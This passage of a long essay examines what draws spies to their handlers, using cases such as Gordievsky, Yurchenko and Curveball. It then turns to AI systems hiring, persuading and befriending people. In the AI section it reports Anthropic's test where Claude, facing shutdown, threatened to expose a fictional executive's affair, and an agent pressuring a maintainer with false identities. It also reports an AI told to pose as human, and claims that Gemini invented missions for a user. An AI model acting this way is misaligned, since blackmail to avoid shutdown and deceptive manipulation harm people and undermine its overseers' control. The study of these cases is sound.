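The two accounts disagree about when spies feel remorse. The Slammer researchers found that it came only after arrest and concerned the spy's own suffering and his family's, while Charney places it soon after recruitment. The spies may have been describing different feelings, since someone can regret getting into trouble without feeling guilty about giving away secrets.

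### Trapped by a threat or by one's own acts

The KGB trapped John Vassall first with a threat and then with the papers he had given it. Hourihan records no threat by Kuo, who was Bergersen's friend and took him out to dinner. By July 2007 Bergersen had nevertheless put himself in much the same legal position as Vassall.

Someone who is blackmailed before he has handed anything over can still report it as a victim, if he trusts his employer enough, but once he has passed secrets, reporting the handler means confessing. A source also has less cause to resent a handler who has made no threats. The risk of exposure continues after the contact ends. Hanssen stopped in 1991, but the Russians still had the records and fingerprints that later identified him.

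Kuo had recordings and could have used Bergersen's own acts to threaten him, but there is no evidence that he needed to. Bergersen showed no sign of wanting to stop, and he still hoped for a share in the business. Cialdini's principle of commitment and consistency could also explain why he continued. He had no safe way out, but he may not have felt trapped before his arrest.

### A way to come forward

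The remedies differ too. A government can weaken blackmail by no longer punishing people for the secret behind it, as Britain eventually did for gay officials. It cannot make passing secrets harmless, but it can decide how to treat someone who admits to doing so. The Slammer researchers suggested that the intelligence agencies consider ways to make it easier for spies to approach the authorities.

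Very few spies have avoided punishment this way. Three of the 209 Americans in Herbig's database received immunity from prosecution, and all three began spying before 1990. Confession was also one of the less common ways cases came to light.

Charney proposes a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation (NOIR). According to American Thinker's *New Deal for Insider Spies Could Have Prevented Snowden Case* (2014), spies who came to it voluntarily would face penalties other than prison, because Charney considers learning what was lost more important than punishment. NOIR4USA's *Benefits of the NOIR Concept* adds that spying would end sooner and that some of those who came forward could work as double agents.

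The obvious objection is that such an office rewards betrayal. Somebody whose reports had led to executions might never go to prison, and a person tempted to spy might count on the office as insurance. NOIR4USA's *Rationales for the NOIR Concept* answers that punishments should stay severe, or become harsher, for spies who are caught. It compares these punishments to sheepdogs that frighten the flock from every side except the one where the pen is open.

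The answer only partly works. A spy who is confident of escaping has little reason to use the office, and many caught spies told investigators they had been certain they could avoid capture. The spies most likely to come in would be those who thought they were close to arrest, and the government might soon have caught some of them anyway. The Slammer prisoners said they had thought about confessing, but prisoners have reasons to remember having done so.

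Governments already trade leniency for information after an arrest, which weakens the objection. A court reduced Kuo's sentence from more than 15 years to five, largely because he helped to convict Fondren. His new term was only three months longer than Bergersen's.

An early confession could also prevent much more harm than a late one. By his own account, Hanssen told a priest about his spying in 1981 and broke off contact with the GRU. If he had trusted the FBI enough to confess to it as well, he could not have betrayed American war plans after 1985. But the bureau would have had to show mercy to a man who had already given up one of its sources. Sparing early confessors from prison seems worth trying, though nobody knows how many would believe the promise. They would have to tell everything and keep none of the money, and those whose betrayals had cost lives would receive less leniency.

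Fondren and Bergersen needed an easy way to report an odd friendship before it became a crime. An office for repentant spies would not have suited them very well, since neither seems to have thought of himself as a spy. Fondren came close to reporting his friendship with Kuo on 10 August 2007, when FBI agents interviewed him on a pretext to find out about the relationship. He told them about Kuo's contacts in Taiwan and China, but left out the papers he was writing. Two days later he emailed Kuo about the "strange visit". The opinion paper that led to his espionage conviction followed on 3 November.

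## Oleg Gordievsky: the promise of rescue

David Charney's office for repentant spies could work only if the spies believed a government's promise. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for MI6, trusted his life to a British promise to get him out of the Soviet Union if the KGB came to suspect him. In July 1985 the British drove him into Finland in the boot of a car.

The fullest account is Ben Macintyre's biography, which Foy (2019) reviewed at length for the CIA's journal in *The Spy and the Traitor*. KCSI's *Obituary Oleg Gordievsky* attributes the biography's detail partly to a more permissive attitude in the British secret services. Much of the story therefore probably comes from people who had reason to be proud of it.

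### A plan kept ready for years

Gordievsky joined the KGB in 1962, following his older brother and his father. The KGB sent him to Copenhagen, which he liked very much. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 helped turn him against the Soviet system. A university friend who had defected mentioned Gordievsky's doubts to Western officials, and an MI6 officer went to see him. Gordievsky later told the officer that he had not reported their meeting to the KGB. Foy dates his recruitment to 1973.

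When Gordievsky began lending KGB documents to the British to copy, he asked for an escape plan. MI6's plan, code-named PIMLICO, was for its officers to drive him over the Finnish border.

The promise of rescue mostly required MI6 to spend time and take risks, and no public account gives its financial cost. Officers regularly rehearsed every detail of the escape so that they could carry it out at a moment's notice. Macintyre writes in *How the KGB Closed In On Its Most Notorious Double Agent* that by May 1985 the plan was seven years old and MI6 had never brought anyone out of the Soviet Union. For part of that time the service was apparently getting nothing in return, since Foy writes that Gordievsky made contact again only after the KGB posted him to London in 1982.

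The people who carried out the plan also took a large risk. The MI6 station chief in Moscow, Raymond Asquith, and his deputy, Andrew Gibbs, drove to the rendezvous with their wives and Asquith's 15-month-old daughter, according to the Stratford Herald's *Oleg Gordievsky the spy who helped avert a nuclear war*. Their excuse for the journey was that Gibbs's wife needed medical treatment in Finland. The Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, had to approve the operation personally. In the quarrel that followed, Britain and the Soviet Union each expelled 31 suspected intelligence officers.

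### "I will go back"

In his first three months of reporting from London, Gordievsky gave MI6 more intelligence than any previous source had in the same length of time. Among other things, he reported that Soviet leaders really believed the West was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. In May 1985 the KGB summoned him to Moscow, supposedly to confirm him as its chief in London.

Accounts differ on how freely he decided to go. Macintyre writes that MI6 offered him the chance to stay in Britain with his family, and that he thought hard before saying "I will go back". Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies*, which draws on an interview with Gordievsky, reports that his handlers told him they had seen no sign of trouble and urged him to go. They stood to gain if he went, because a source running the KGB's London station would have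 been extremely valuable.

Gordievsky told the magazine he knew the summons was "a death sentence". He may have been less certain at the time than he remembered, since he would hardly have boarded the plane if he had been sure. The officers went over the escape plan with him again before he left. The plan probably made the risk look acceptable, so it served MI6's interests as well as his own.

It's harder to say how the plan affected his willingness to spy in general. He had a standing offer to defect and never seriously considered it. His break with the Soviet system also came before the plan. Adolf Tolkachev twice turned down an escape plan and kept spying, so a believable rescue isn't essential to everyone. But Gordievsky asked for his early on, which suggests it mattered to him.

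### The family left in Moscow

The KGB had searched and bugged Gordievsky's flat before he arrived. Its officers questioned him over drugged brandy, brought his wife Leila and their two daughters back from London, and then sent him to a sanatorium and kept watching him. It is still unclear who betrayed him. Aldrich Ames named him on 13 June, after the KGB had already called him home.

In July Gordievsky stood outside a Moscow bakery with a Safeway carrier bag, the signal that he needed help. A man carrying a Harrods bag walked past eating a Mars bar, to show that MI6 had understood. Gordievsky slipped away from his watchers and travelled some 500 miles to the meeting place. He knew he had crossed the border when the music in the car changed from pop to Sibelius's *Finlandia*.

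He had left behind his wife, Leila, and their daughters, aged five and three. Leila was the daughter of a KGB general and knew nothing of his spying. When he sounded her out about leaving the country, she told him not to be "idiotic", and he did not trust her enough to explain.

Leila lost her job and her flat and lived under virtual house arrest. She changed the children's surnames. A military court condemned Gordievsky to death in his absence, and the KGB told Leila she could have her property back if she divorced him, which she did. The Soviet government rejected British requests to let the family go. In September 1991, after the failed coup in Moscow, a new KGB chief, Vadim Bakatin, released them. The couple separated for good two years later.

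MI6 had promised Gordievsky a rescue that its own officers could carry out, but it could not promise to free people whom the Soviet government was determined to keep. Hiding his spying from Leila had protected him, but it also denied her any say in a decision that left her held in the Soviet Union for six years.

### A bargain no court will enforce

Even a promise the service is fully able to keep is hard to believe, because the source has to spy first. The service keeps its side of the deal later, often after he has lost the access that made him valuable. By then it has his information and can save money by doing less than it promised. A builder treated this way could sue, but American courts have refused to hear such claims from spies since the 19th century.

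William Lloyd's estate brought the original case, *Totten v. U S*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in the mid-1870s. Lloyd was said to have made a contract with President Lincoln in July 1861 to spy behind Confederate lines for $200 a month. The lower court found that he had stayed there for the whole war and sent back information, but received only his expenses. At the agreed rate, he would have earned roughly $9,000.

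The justices had no objection to the contract itself, because Lincoln could lawfully have paid Lloyd from a fund under his control. But both sides must have understood that the arrangement had to stay secret forever, so a public lawsuit would break the agreement. Spies therefore had to rely on whatever the officials in charge of the fund chose to pay them.

The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005). A husband and wife, suing as John and Jane Doe, said the husband had been a senior diplomat for a country hostile to the United States. By their account, they had wanted to defect, but CIA officers persuaded them to stay and spy for a fixed period. In return, they said, the agency promised to bring them to America and ensure their "financial and personal security for life". The government neither confirmed nor denied any of this, so this account comes only from the couple.

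By their account, the CIA kept its promise at first. It gave them new names, helped them become citizens and paid them a living allowance. It reduced the allowance as John Doe's salary rose, and he eventually agreed that it should stop while he was working. He lost his job in 1997 after a merger. He said he could not find another because the CIA restricted the kinds of work he could do. The agency first wrote that it no longer had the money to help. The couple claimed it later told them that what they had already received was adequate for their services. They appealed to the CIA's director and to a panel of its former officials, and lost both times.

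Two lower courts allowed part of the case to proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw it out. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that closed hearings and other safeguards could not fully protect the secret relationship. He also feared "graymail", the practice of suing in the hope that the CIA will pay rather than risk disclosure. He argued that even a small chance of a court identifying a source could frighten other sources into silence.

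This last argument is weaker than it looks, because sources who fear exposure presumably also fear destitution, and under the ruling an American promise of lifelong support has no legal force. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but noted that Congress could change the rule and allow some claims under procedures that protect secrets. The Does could appeal only to the CIA's director and its former officials. A small closed tribunal, independent of the agency, seems a reasonable compromise.

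### What takes the place of a court

A source who cannot go to court needs other reasons to believe the promise. Money banked in advance, like Tolkachev's, helps only partly because the service still controls it. But a stated balance makes it harder to dispute later what the source was owed. The Does had only a phrase about security for life, with no amount stated.

Most sources know only one or two people in the service, so they often have to treat a handler's promise as the whole service's promise. The handler may be sincere, but he will eventually move to another post, retire or die, and the officials who control the budget 20 years later may never have heard of him.

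A detailed plan can be more convincing than a general assurance. MI6 could show Gordievsky a route and a set of signals, and as a professional, he could judge whether they made sense. But he could not check whether MI6 would carry out the plan, and the service had no earlier Soviet escape to point to.

A service also has a reason to look after former sources who are no longer useful, because its reputation affects whether other people will spy for it. But secrecy hides most of the evidence of how it treats them. A KGB officer considering spying for MI6 could not have asked its former sources, but after 1985 he could have known about Gordievsky. MI6 bought Gordievsky a house, and although he lived under an assumed name, he published books with the historian Christopher Andrew and met Thatcher and President Reagan. The officer could also have known what had happened to Leila.

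### Vitaly Yurchenko goes home

The KGB understood the value of damaging this kind of reputation. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who defected to the United States shortly after Gordievsky's escape and went back three months later, told the Americans that the KGB tried to persuade defectors to return. *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed his Mind* (Fagone, 2018) reports that each return cast doubt on the defectors who followed.

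He had walked into the American consulate in Rome on 1 August 1985, believing he was dying of stomach cancer. The CIA promised him a steady income, free health care for life and secrecy. He wanted secrecy because the KGB would not punish his wife and son without legal proof of his treason. The information he gave about 55 to 60 KGB sources led the Americans to Edward Lee Howard, the former CIA employee, and Ronald Pelton, who had worked for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

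In late September the CIA took him to Montreal to see a former mistress, the wife of a Soviet diplomat, whom he hoped to bring to America. She called him a traitor and shut the door. While he was there, he read in a newspaper that the CIA had acquired an important Soviet defector. The story did not give his exact name, but someone had leaked the details, and his handlers suspected the CIA's director, William Casey. "You've betrayed me and my family," he told his main handler. The Americans later warned him that he might have to testify against Pelton in open court. CIA doctors then found that he had a minor bowel disorder, not cancer. The news seemed to crush him, perhaps because he now had to live with what he had done.

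The CIA also cared for Yurchenko poorly in more ordinary ways. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Reportedly Ignored Yurchenko Depression* cites officials who said the agency sometimes left him with junior officers and guards who spoke no Russian. Time's *The Spy Who Returned to the Cold* reports that many CIA officials agreed his handlers had failed to form a strong bond with him. On 2 November he was at a Georgetown restaurant with one inexperienced guard. He said that if he did not come back it would not be the guard's fault, then walked to the Soviet embassy. Two days later he told the press that the CIA had kidnapped and drugged him.

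Some American officers long suspected that the KGB had sent him to mislead them. Former KGB officers have since said that he was a genuine defector with many personal problems. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief in Washington, knew from secret American reports how much he had revealed. The KGB gave him a medal anyway, because punishing him might have led the CIA to ask how the KGB knew.

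Yurchenko might well have gone home even if everyone had kept quiet. He was lonely and the woman had rejected him, and no intelligence service could have promised to prevent either. But he had specifically asked for two things, secrecy and money, and within two months the Americans had failed to provide the secrecy.

William Webster, the CIA's new director, told a Senate subcommittee in 1987 that the agency had afterwards assigned many more officers to defectors. He also said that foreign services harassed defectors with letters and telephone calls, sometimes to discourage others, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Tightens Watch on Soviet Defectors* reported. The Soviet press claimed that America squeezed defectors like lemons and threw them away. The subcommittee's staff disagreed, concluding that most defectors wished the Americans had squeezed them a little more, according to The Christian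 Science Monitor's *US vacuum in handling Soviet defectors*. Some defectors had spent years doing odd jobs.

### Curveball and the German visa

A reward that everyone believes in also attracts people who have no true information to offer. In November 1999 an Iraqi in his late twenties landed in Munich and asked for asylum. He told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. They sent him to a refugee centre, where he joined a long line of Iraqis hoping for visas.

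He then changed his story and told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team fitting out trucks to brew biological weapons. The BND gave him two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. The Americans knew him as "Curveball". CIA officials later concluded that he had combined facts, internet research and office gossip to get a German visa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. In 2005 he still insisted that the story was true.

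The prospect of asylum gave him a strong reason to make himself important. Several hundred Iraqi refugees reached Germany each month, and few of them had useful information about weapons. Once he had asylum, in 2001, he largely stopped cooperating and asked for money more often. By then he could not easily have withdrawn the story, because he depended on the BND for his safety and his home. A former British official thought he must have been terrified that someone would expose the lie.

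The visa helps explain why Curveball told the story, but it is a weaker explanation for why governments believed him. The BND would not let the Americans question him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on 95 of his reports without trying to check his background. CIA analysts found the reports convincing partly because they matched their existing suspicions. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had a large, hidden capacity to make biological weapons. The presidential commission on weapons intelligence found in 2005 that this judgment was wrong and had rested largely on Curveball's information.

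*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) shows that CIA officers questioned Curveball's reliability before Secretary of State Colin Powell used his claims at the United Nations in February 2003. German officials said that Curveball had never claimed to have seen anyone produce germ weapons, and that the Americans had exaggerated his account.

A service could protect itself by withholding the reward until it had checked the information. But an honest source would then have to wait, perhaps in danger, and trust the service to judge him fairly. A source who gets his visa early, however, has less reason to go on helping. Delaying the reward also does little good if the service checks the information badly, as the BND and the Americans did.

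The BND continued to support Curveball, giving him a furnished flat, language lessons and enough money to live on without working. It moved him twice because it feared for his life. In the summer of 2005, when the *Los Angeles Times* asked to interview him, BND officials told him he would lose all of this support if he talked.

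## What AI systems have so far got people to do

Every source described so far dealt with human beings, even Robert Hanssen, who knew his handlers only through letters. A non-human recruiter would be an AI system that tried to get a person to work secretly for it, whether or not the person knew it was an AI. None of the experiments and incidents below involved an AI system running a secret source. Such a case may still exist, since an intelligence service that had done this would have good reason to keep it secret.

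The evidence concerns smaller things than spying. People have signed up to run errands for AI systems, changed their opinions after talking to them, given money to charity at their prompting and grown fond of them. Researchers measured much of this in experiments, and in the two most informative ones they did not tell participants that they might be talking to a machine. Incidents outside experiments are harder to interpret, and two of the most alarming involve men who had chosen to talk to a chatbot.

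### Errands for money

RentAHuman opened in early February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents hire people. An AI agent is a program that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. People list their skills, location and price. Once a company or developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search the listings, post a task and pay the worker afterwards. The Decoder reported that early offers included $5 for photographs and $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign".

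The platform's founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims it attracted 500,000 users in its first two weeks, according to *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the platform's own count had passed 776,000 by July. Signing up doesn't commit anyone to anything, however, and the JURIST writer joined mostly out of curiosity.

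In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 public listings downloaded from the site on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker. For about a third of the listings, the poster had used a software connection instead of the ordinary web page. A person can do that too, so it doesn't prove that an AI chose the task, but one such account posted 20 tasks, typically about half a minute apart.

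Some of the tasks were elaborate. An account called "Clawdia" posted a job delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot's shell, with the explanation "I need a body." A third advertised for workers to phone a public library and send the answers straight to a computer.

There is much less evidence of completed and paid work. The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers. Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for how many places were filled, but even their total of 295 would be only about 2%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker assigned. One of the two researchers tried a task that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. A reporter who describes a similar experience in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging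 at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing.

The site had more listings by the end of May, but it is still unclear how much work people did. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 real tasks in a 31 May snapshot, of which 404 were already marked "cancelled". Only 72 had a label naming an AI agent or bot as the customer, and these came from about 20 account names. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

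Almost half of the 779 tasks involved doing something in the physical world, and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. About 19% called for work, availability or evidence on several occasions, the closest thing on the site to continuing service. But YeckehZaare could see only what customers asked for, not what workers did or received.

Everyone who joins RentAHuman knows that it exists to let AI agents hire people, but they can't tell who is behind a particular task. The poster was listed as "human" in the site's data for 300 of the 303 listings from February, including every one that came through a software connection. Workers may not know what a task is for either. Mehta and Deshkumar classed 12 listings as reconnaissance or checking facts on the ground, and in one of them the worker had to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person.

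The RentAHuman listings show that software can advertise small jobs and attract applicants. Someone who took such a job might help an intelligence service without knowing it, but running one errand does not make a person a source. The listings don't show an AI agent paying someone to betray an employer, or paying the same person for years.

### Opinions and donations

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

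In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000.

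The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a statement beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing when their partner gave them false information.

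An AI might therefore lose much of its advantage if it could send only a few lines at a time, as in the radio messages that Ana Montes received from Cuba. It would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

Changing an opinion is easier than getting somebody to act, so the fourth experiment involved real money. Participants talked by text to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each participant could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, participants could lose at most the £1 they had just been given.

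In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. For those from the first three experiments who replied, five to ten months had passed since their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

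These results are impressive for a conversation of a few minutes, but they are weak evidence about lasting service as a source. A handler talks to a source repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. They identify this as a question for future research.

It is also uncertain how much the participants' ignorance mattered. The researchers cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. That gives some reason to think an AI could succeed openly, but reading a labelled message about politics is very different from trusting an AI enough to take a risk.

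### A threat to a fictional executive

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested what an AI system might do when people stood in the way of its goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the company's account. Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. that day. It wrote him a message threatening to tell his wife and superiors about the affair.

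Anthropic described this as a model independently choosing a harmful action, and said it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

The test showed that a model could find compromising information in correspondence and use it to make a threat, but not whether the threat would have worked, because the executive was fictional. A real executive might have given in, told his wife or called the company's security staff.

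The demand was also very different from the one John Vassall faced. Claude was trying to prevent a single event a few hours away, whereas the KGB wanted a steady supply of documents. Anthropic noted that models could conceivably act against people over a longer period, but it built its blackmail scenario around an imminent deadline.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a real person, the maintainer of a piece of software, who refused.

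### Trust after a week on WhatsApp

Romance scams take a lot of time, as East Germany's "Romeo" operations did. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or for scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and many of those had been trafficked. These workers spent weeks or months befriending strangers by text message before the strangers were pressured to put money into fake investments.

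In one scam operation that researchers mapped, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. The researchers think AI could take over most of this work, and report that scam organisations already use language models widely. Interviewees said that senior staff handled the final stage of taking the victim's money themselves, because weeks of work depended on it and they considered it too important to leave to a machine.

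Gressel and colleagues tested how well an AI could build trust. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system told to deny being an AI. The researchers also made the AI pause, send short messages and make small typing errors. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic.

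On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished the week, about ten (46%) installed it when the AI asked and about four (18%) when the human did. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages. One said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Some had briefly suspected that it was an AI but accepted an excuse.

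The trial is valuable because it lasted longer than a single conversation and ended with a request. But it was very small, and the volunteers had agreed in advance to keep talking. The AI recommended a productivity tool and the human partners a puzzle game, so some people may have preferred the AI's app. The human partners were also beginners doing this as part of their ordinary jobs, and an experienced fraudster or case officer would probably have done better. The result supports the idea that an AI can win trust over a week by pretending to be human. But installing a free app is a small favour to a new friend, so the trial doesn't show how much anyone would risk for the AI.

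### Two men and their chatbots

The volunteers in that trial thought they were talking to a person, but Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old Englishman, knew his companion was a chatbot. He had created her on Replika, an app for making artificial friends, and called her Sarai. The BBC reported that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with her (Singleton, Gerken and McMahon, 2023). On Christmas Day 2021 he broke into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act, and received a nine-year sentence.

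The dates make it hard to blame the chatbot for the plan. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) records that Chail told a psychiatrist he had conceived the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre by British troops at Amritsar. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and did not join Replika until 2 December.

Once Chail had joined, the chatbot, Sarai, gave him company and some approval. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. When he asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, the chatbot told him this would be all right. He also believed he would be with Sarai after his death, and told a psychiatrist that this had been quite a big part of his motivation.

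Other replies could have discouraged him. On 11 December the chatbot had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it. An officer had already seen him and begun to approach, so his account may flatter him, but the conflicting replies show that the chatbot was not pursuing a consistent aim.

Chail's mental state also limits what we can learn from his case about other people. One psychiatrist who treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic around the time of the offences. The psychiatrist also thought his loneliness and suicidal thoughts made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Chail knew he was using an app, but after his arrest he said he thought it could be an angel, so it is hard to class him with either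 the people who knew they were dealing with an AI or those who didn't.

An American lawsuit makes the more serious allegation that a chatbot came up with the plan itself. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had died by suicide, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. According to eNCA's *Florida family sues Google after AI chatbot allegedly coached suicide*, the family claims that Gemini presented itself as conscious and in love with Gavalas. It then allegedly sent him on secret "missions" to free it from captivity, gave him invented intelligence briefings, and told him that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service.

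According to the lawsuit, Gavalas came to believe that the chatbot was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. Fortune (2026) reports that he travelled to the area in tactical gear. The family says he gave up when a truck he was expecting did not appear, and that he died a few days later.

These are allegations by one side in a court case. If they are accurate, Gemini did several things a handler does. It gave Gavalas a cause, set him tasks, turned him against someone who might have helped him, and made him feel loyal to a being that did not exist as he imagined it. But it wasn't collecting secrets from him, and no intelligence service was behind the missions. The case would be evidence that a chatbot can draw a person into dangerous action, but not that it can keep a source safe, calm and useful, which is most of a handler's job.

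### A proposal for digital case officers

*The Digital Case Officer*, published in September 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, proposes how intelligence services could use AI deliberately. It does not describe actual operations. It draws on unclassified sources and on workshops with current and former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry.

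SCSP proposes using AI at every step of the CIA's recruitment cycle. Software would look for people with useful access and signs of discontent, and assess their likely motives, partly using MICE. It would then talk to them online using invented personas. A human officer can develop only a few relationships at a time, but SCSP thinks an AI could manage hundreds. After recruitment, the AI could advise sources on their safety, watch them for signs of stress and help check their reporting.

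SCSP wants an accountable human to have the final say on whether to recruit someone, what to ask of a source, and any action that puts the source in significant danger. In a fictional scene set in 2028, an AI system notices a discontented foreign researcher and messages the researcher for about a week. A human officer then takes over and arranges a meeting in person. The scam compounds divide their work in much the same way.

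The proposal is inconsistent about how much of the relationship a machine could handle. In one passage, SCSP writes that an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray a country. In another, it imagines an AI making friendly small talk for months "until trust is established". The WhatsApp trial gives the second view some support, but it involved only a week of conversation and a free app.

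SCSP also says that America's main adversaries are already moving to use such tools to recruit sources. But it then says only that Americans "should expect" China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to begin doing so, so the passage is better read as a forecast than a report of known operations.

SCSP warns that an AI might pretend to be in love with a target, or exploit a personal tragedy because that seemed the most efficient approach. It also thinks that people risking their lives may need direct contact with a human officer. Sources who discovered that they had taken that risk for a machine could suffer great psychological harm, and would probably be less willing to keep cooperating.

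## Which inducements need a believable human patron

A source takes a risk now for something he may receive much later, so he needs more than a week's friendship or a fee for an errand. He usually has to believe in a patron behind the offer. How much this belief matters for each inducement can be judged by whether a person has to deliver it, whether the source can check that it is real, and whether belief in a patron kept people working in the cases described so far.

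It also matters who runs the AI. One that works for an intelligence service has the service's backing, and a source who learns that his handler is an AI can still rely on the service. An AI acting on its own has only what it can get from people or other programs.

### What each inducement requires

Money paid on delivery depends least on a believable human patron, because a source can count banknotes or check a bank balance, and nobody has to hand over the payment in person. The source can even be wrong about who is paying. James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen took Tai Shen Kuo's money while believing that their information was going to Taiwan.

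Money set aside for a source is a promise to pay him later. Aldrich Ames said the $2 million that the KGB had set aside for him secured his cooperation, and he believed the promise because he knew the KGB. An AI could make the same offer, but without a known institution behind it, a source would have no reason to believe it. Robert Hanssen didn't believe a similar promise and kept spying anyway, so not every source needs to believe the money is there.

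SCSP, the policy group that proposed digital case officers, suggests that an AI could pay a source according to what he produces. That would bring back the old temptation to invent reports. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that AI also makes fabrication easier, because a language model can turn a source's past reports and some real names into a plausible new story. He thinks AI could also help services check their sources, so it is hard to predict which side would gain more.

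People who spy out of conviction need to believe that somebody will use their secrets, because they want their information to achieve something and can seldom see whether it has. The persuasion experiments suggest that an AI could argue well for a cause, but a source would also need a patron he believed in. Pyotr Popov thought that only the United States was strong enough to help the Soviet peasants. The Myerses and Manuel Rocha welcomed their visitors because they thought Havana had sent them.

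Mulligan describes a modern version of this appeal. He expects some people who work on AI to find rivalry with China trivial compared with the danger AI poses to humanity. A CIA officer would have to persuade them that only the United States can ensure AI is developed carefully, so the appeal still depends on a state that can act. Someone who only wants the public to know a secret can publish it without a patron, but he is then a leaker and has no reason to keep reporting to anyone.

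Coercion requires the target to believe that the blackmailer can carry out the threat, but not to like him or know whether he is human. The target may be able to check part of the threat, as John Vassall could when the KGB showed him the photographs. Deepfakes, the realistic false images and recordings that AI can produce, make such checks harder. Scammers already use them to imitate a relative begging for ransom, according to Mulligan.

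Coercion that lasts for years also includes a promise that the secret will stay safe if the victim obeys, but he can't check how many copies of the evidence exist or who has them. Vassall's handlers made obedience easier with sympathy, money and regular meetings, whereas an anonymous program would have only messages and payments. The KGB lost its hold on most of the Soviet Jews it sent to Israel once they arrived. A program would have one advantage there, because a threat of online exposure can follow a person abroad, but it would need a police force to threaten arrest.

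Recognition is easy to give in writing. Hanssen received all his praise that way, and he could not check whether his material had gone "to the very top". He valued the compliment because he knew which organisation it came from. Adolf Tolkachev similarly treated his salary as a measure of what the CIA thought of his work. But the head of East German foreign intelligence cooked and talked politics with Gabriele Gast, which no program could arrange without the real chief's help.

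Affection depends on what the source believes about the other party's mind. In the WhatsApp trial by Gressel and colleagues, the AI's advantage over the human partner was clearest in emotional trust. One volunteer called the AI's company "almost addictive". There was no clear difference in how reliable the volunteers found the two partners.

The lasting attachments in espionage involved more than messages. Gast and the man who recruited her spent weekends together for many years. In Engelsberg Ideas, Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, recalls praying with a source whose country did not allow religion. Another source in the same essay told his CIA officer that he would think about him every day, while the officer would probably think of him once or twice a month. An AI could keep such a person company at any hour, but he also needed someone who could keep his family and his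 tribe alive. He said that the officer held their lives in his hands and had to "be perfect."

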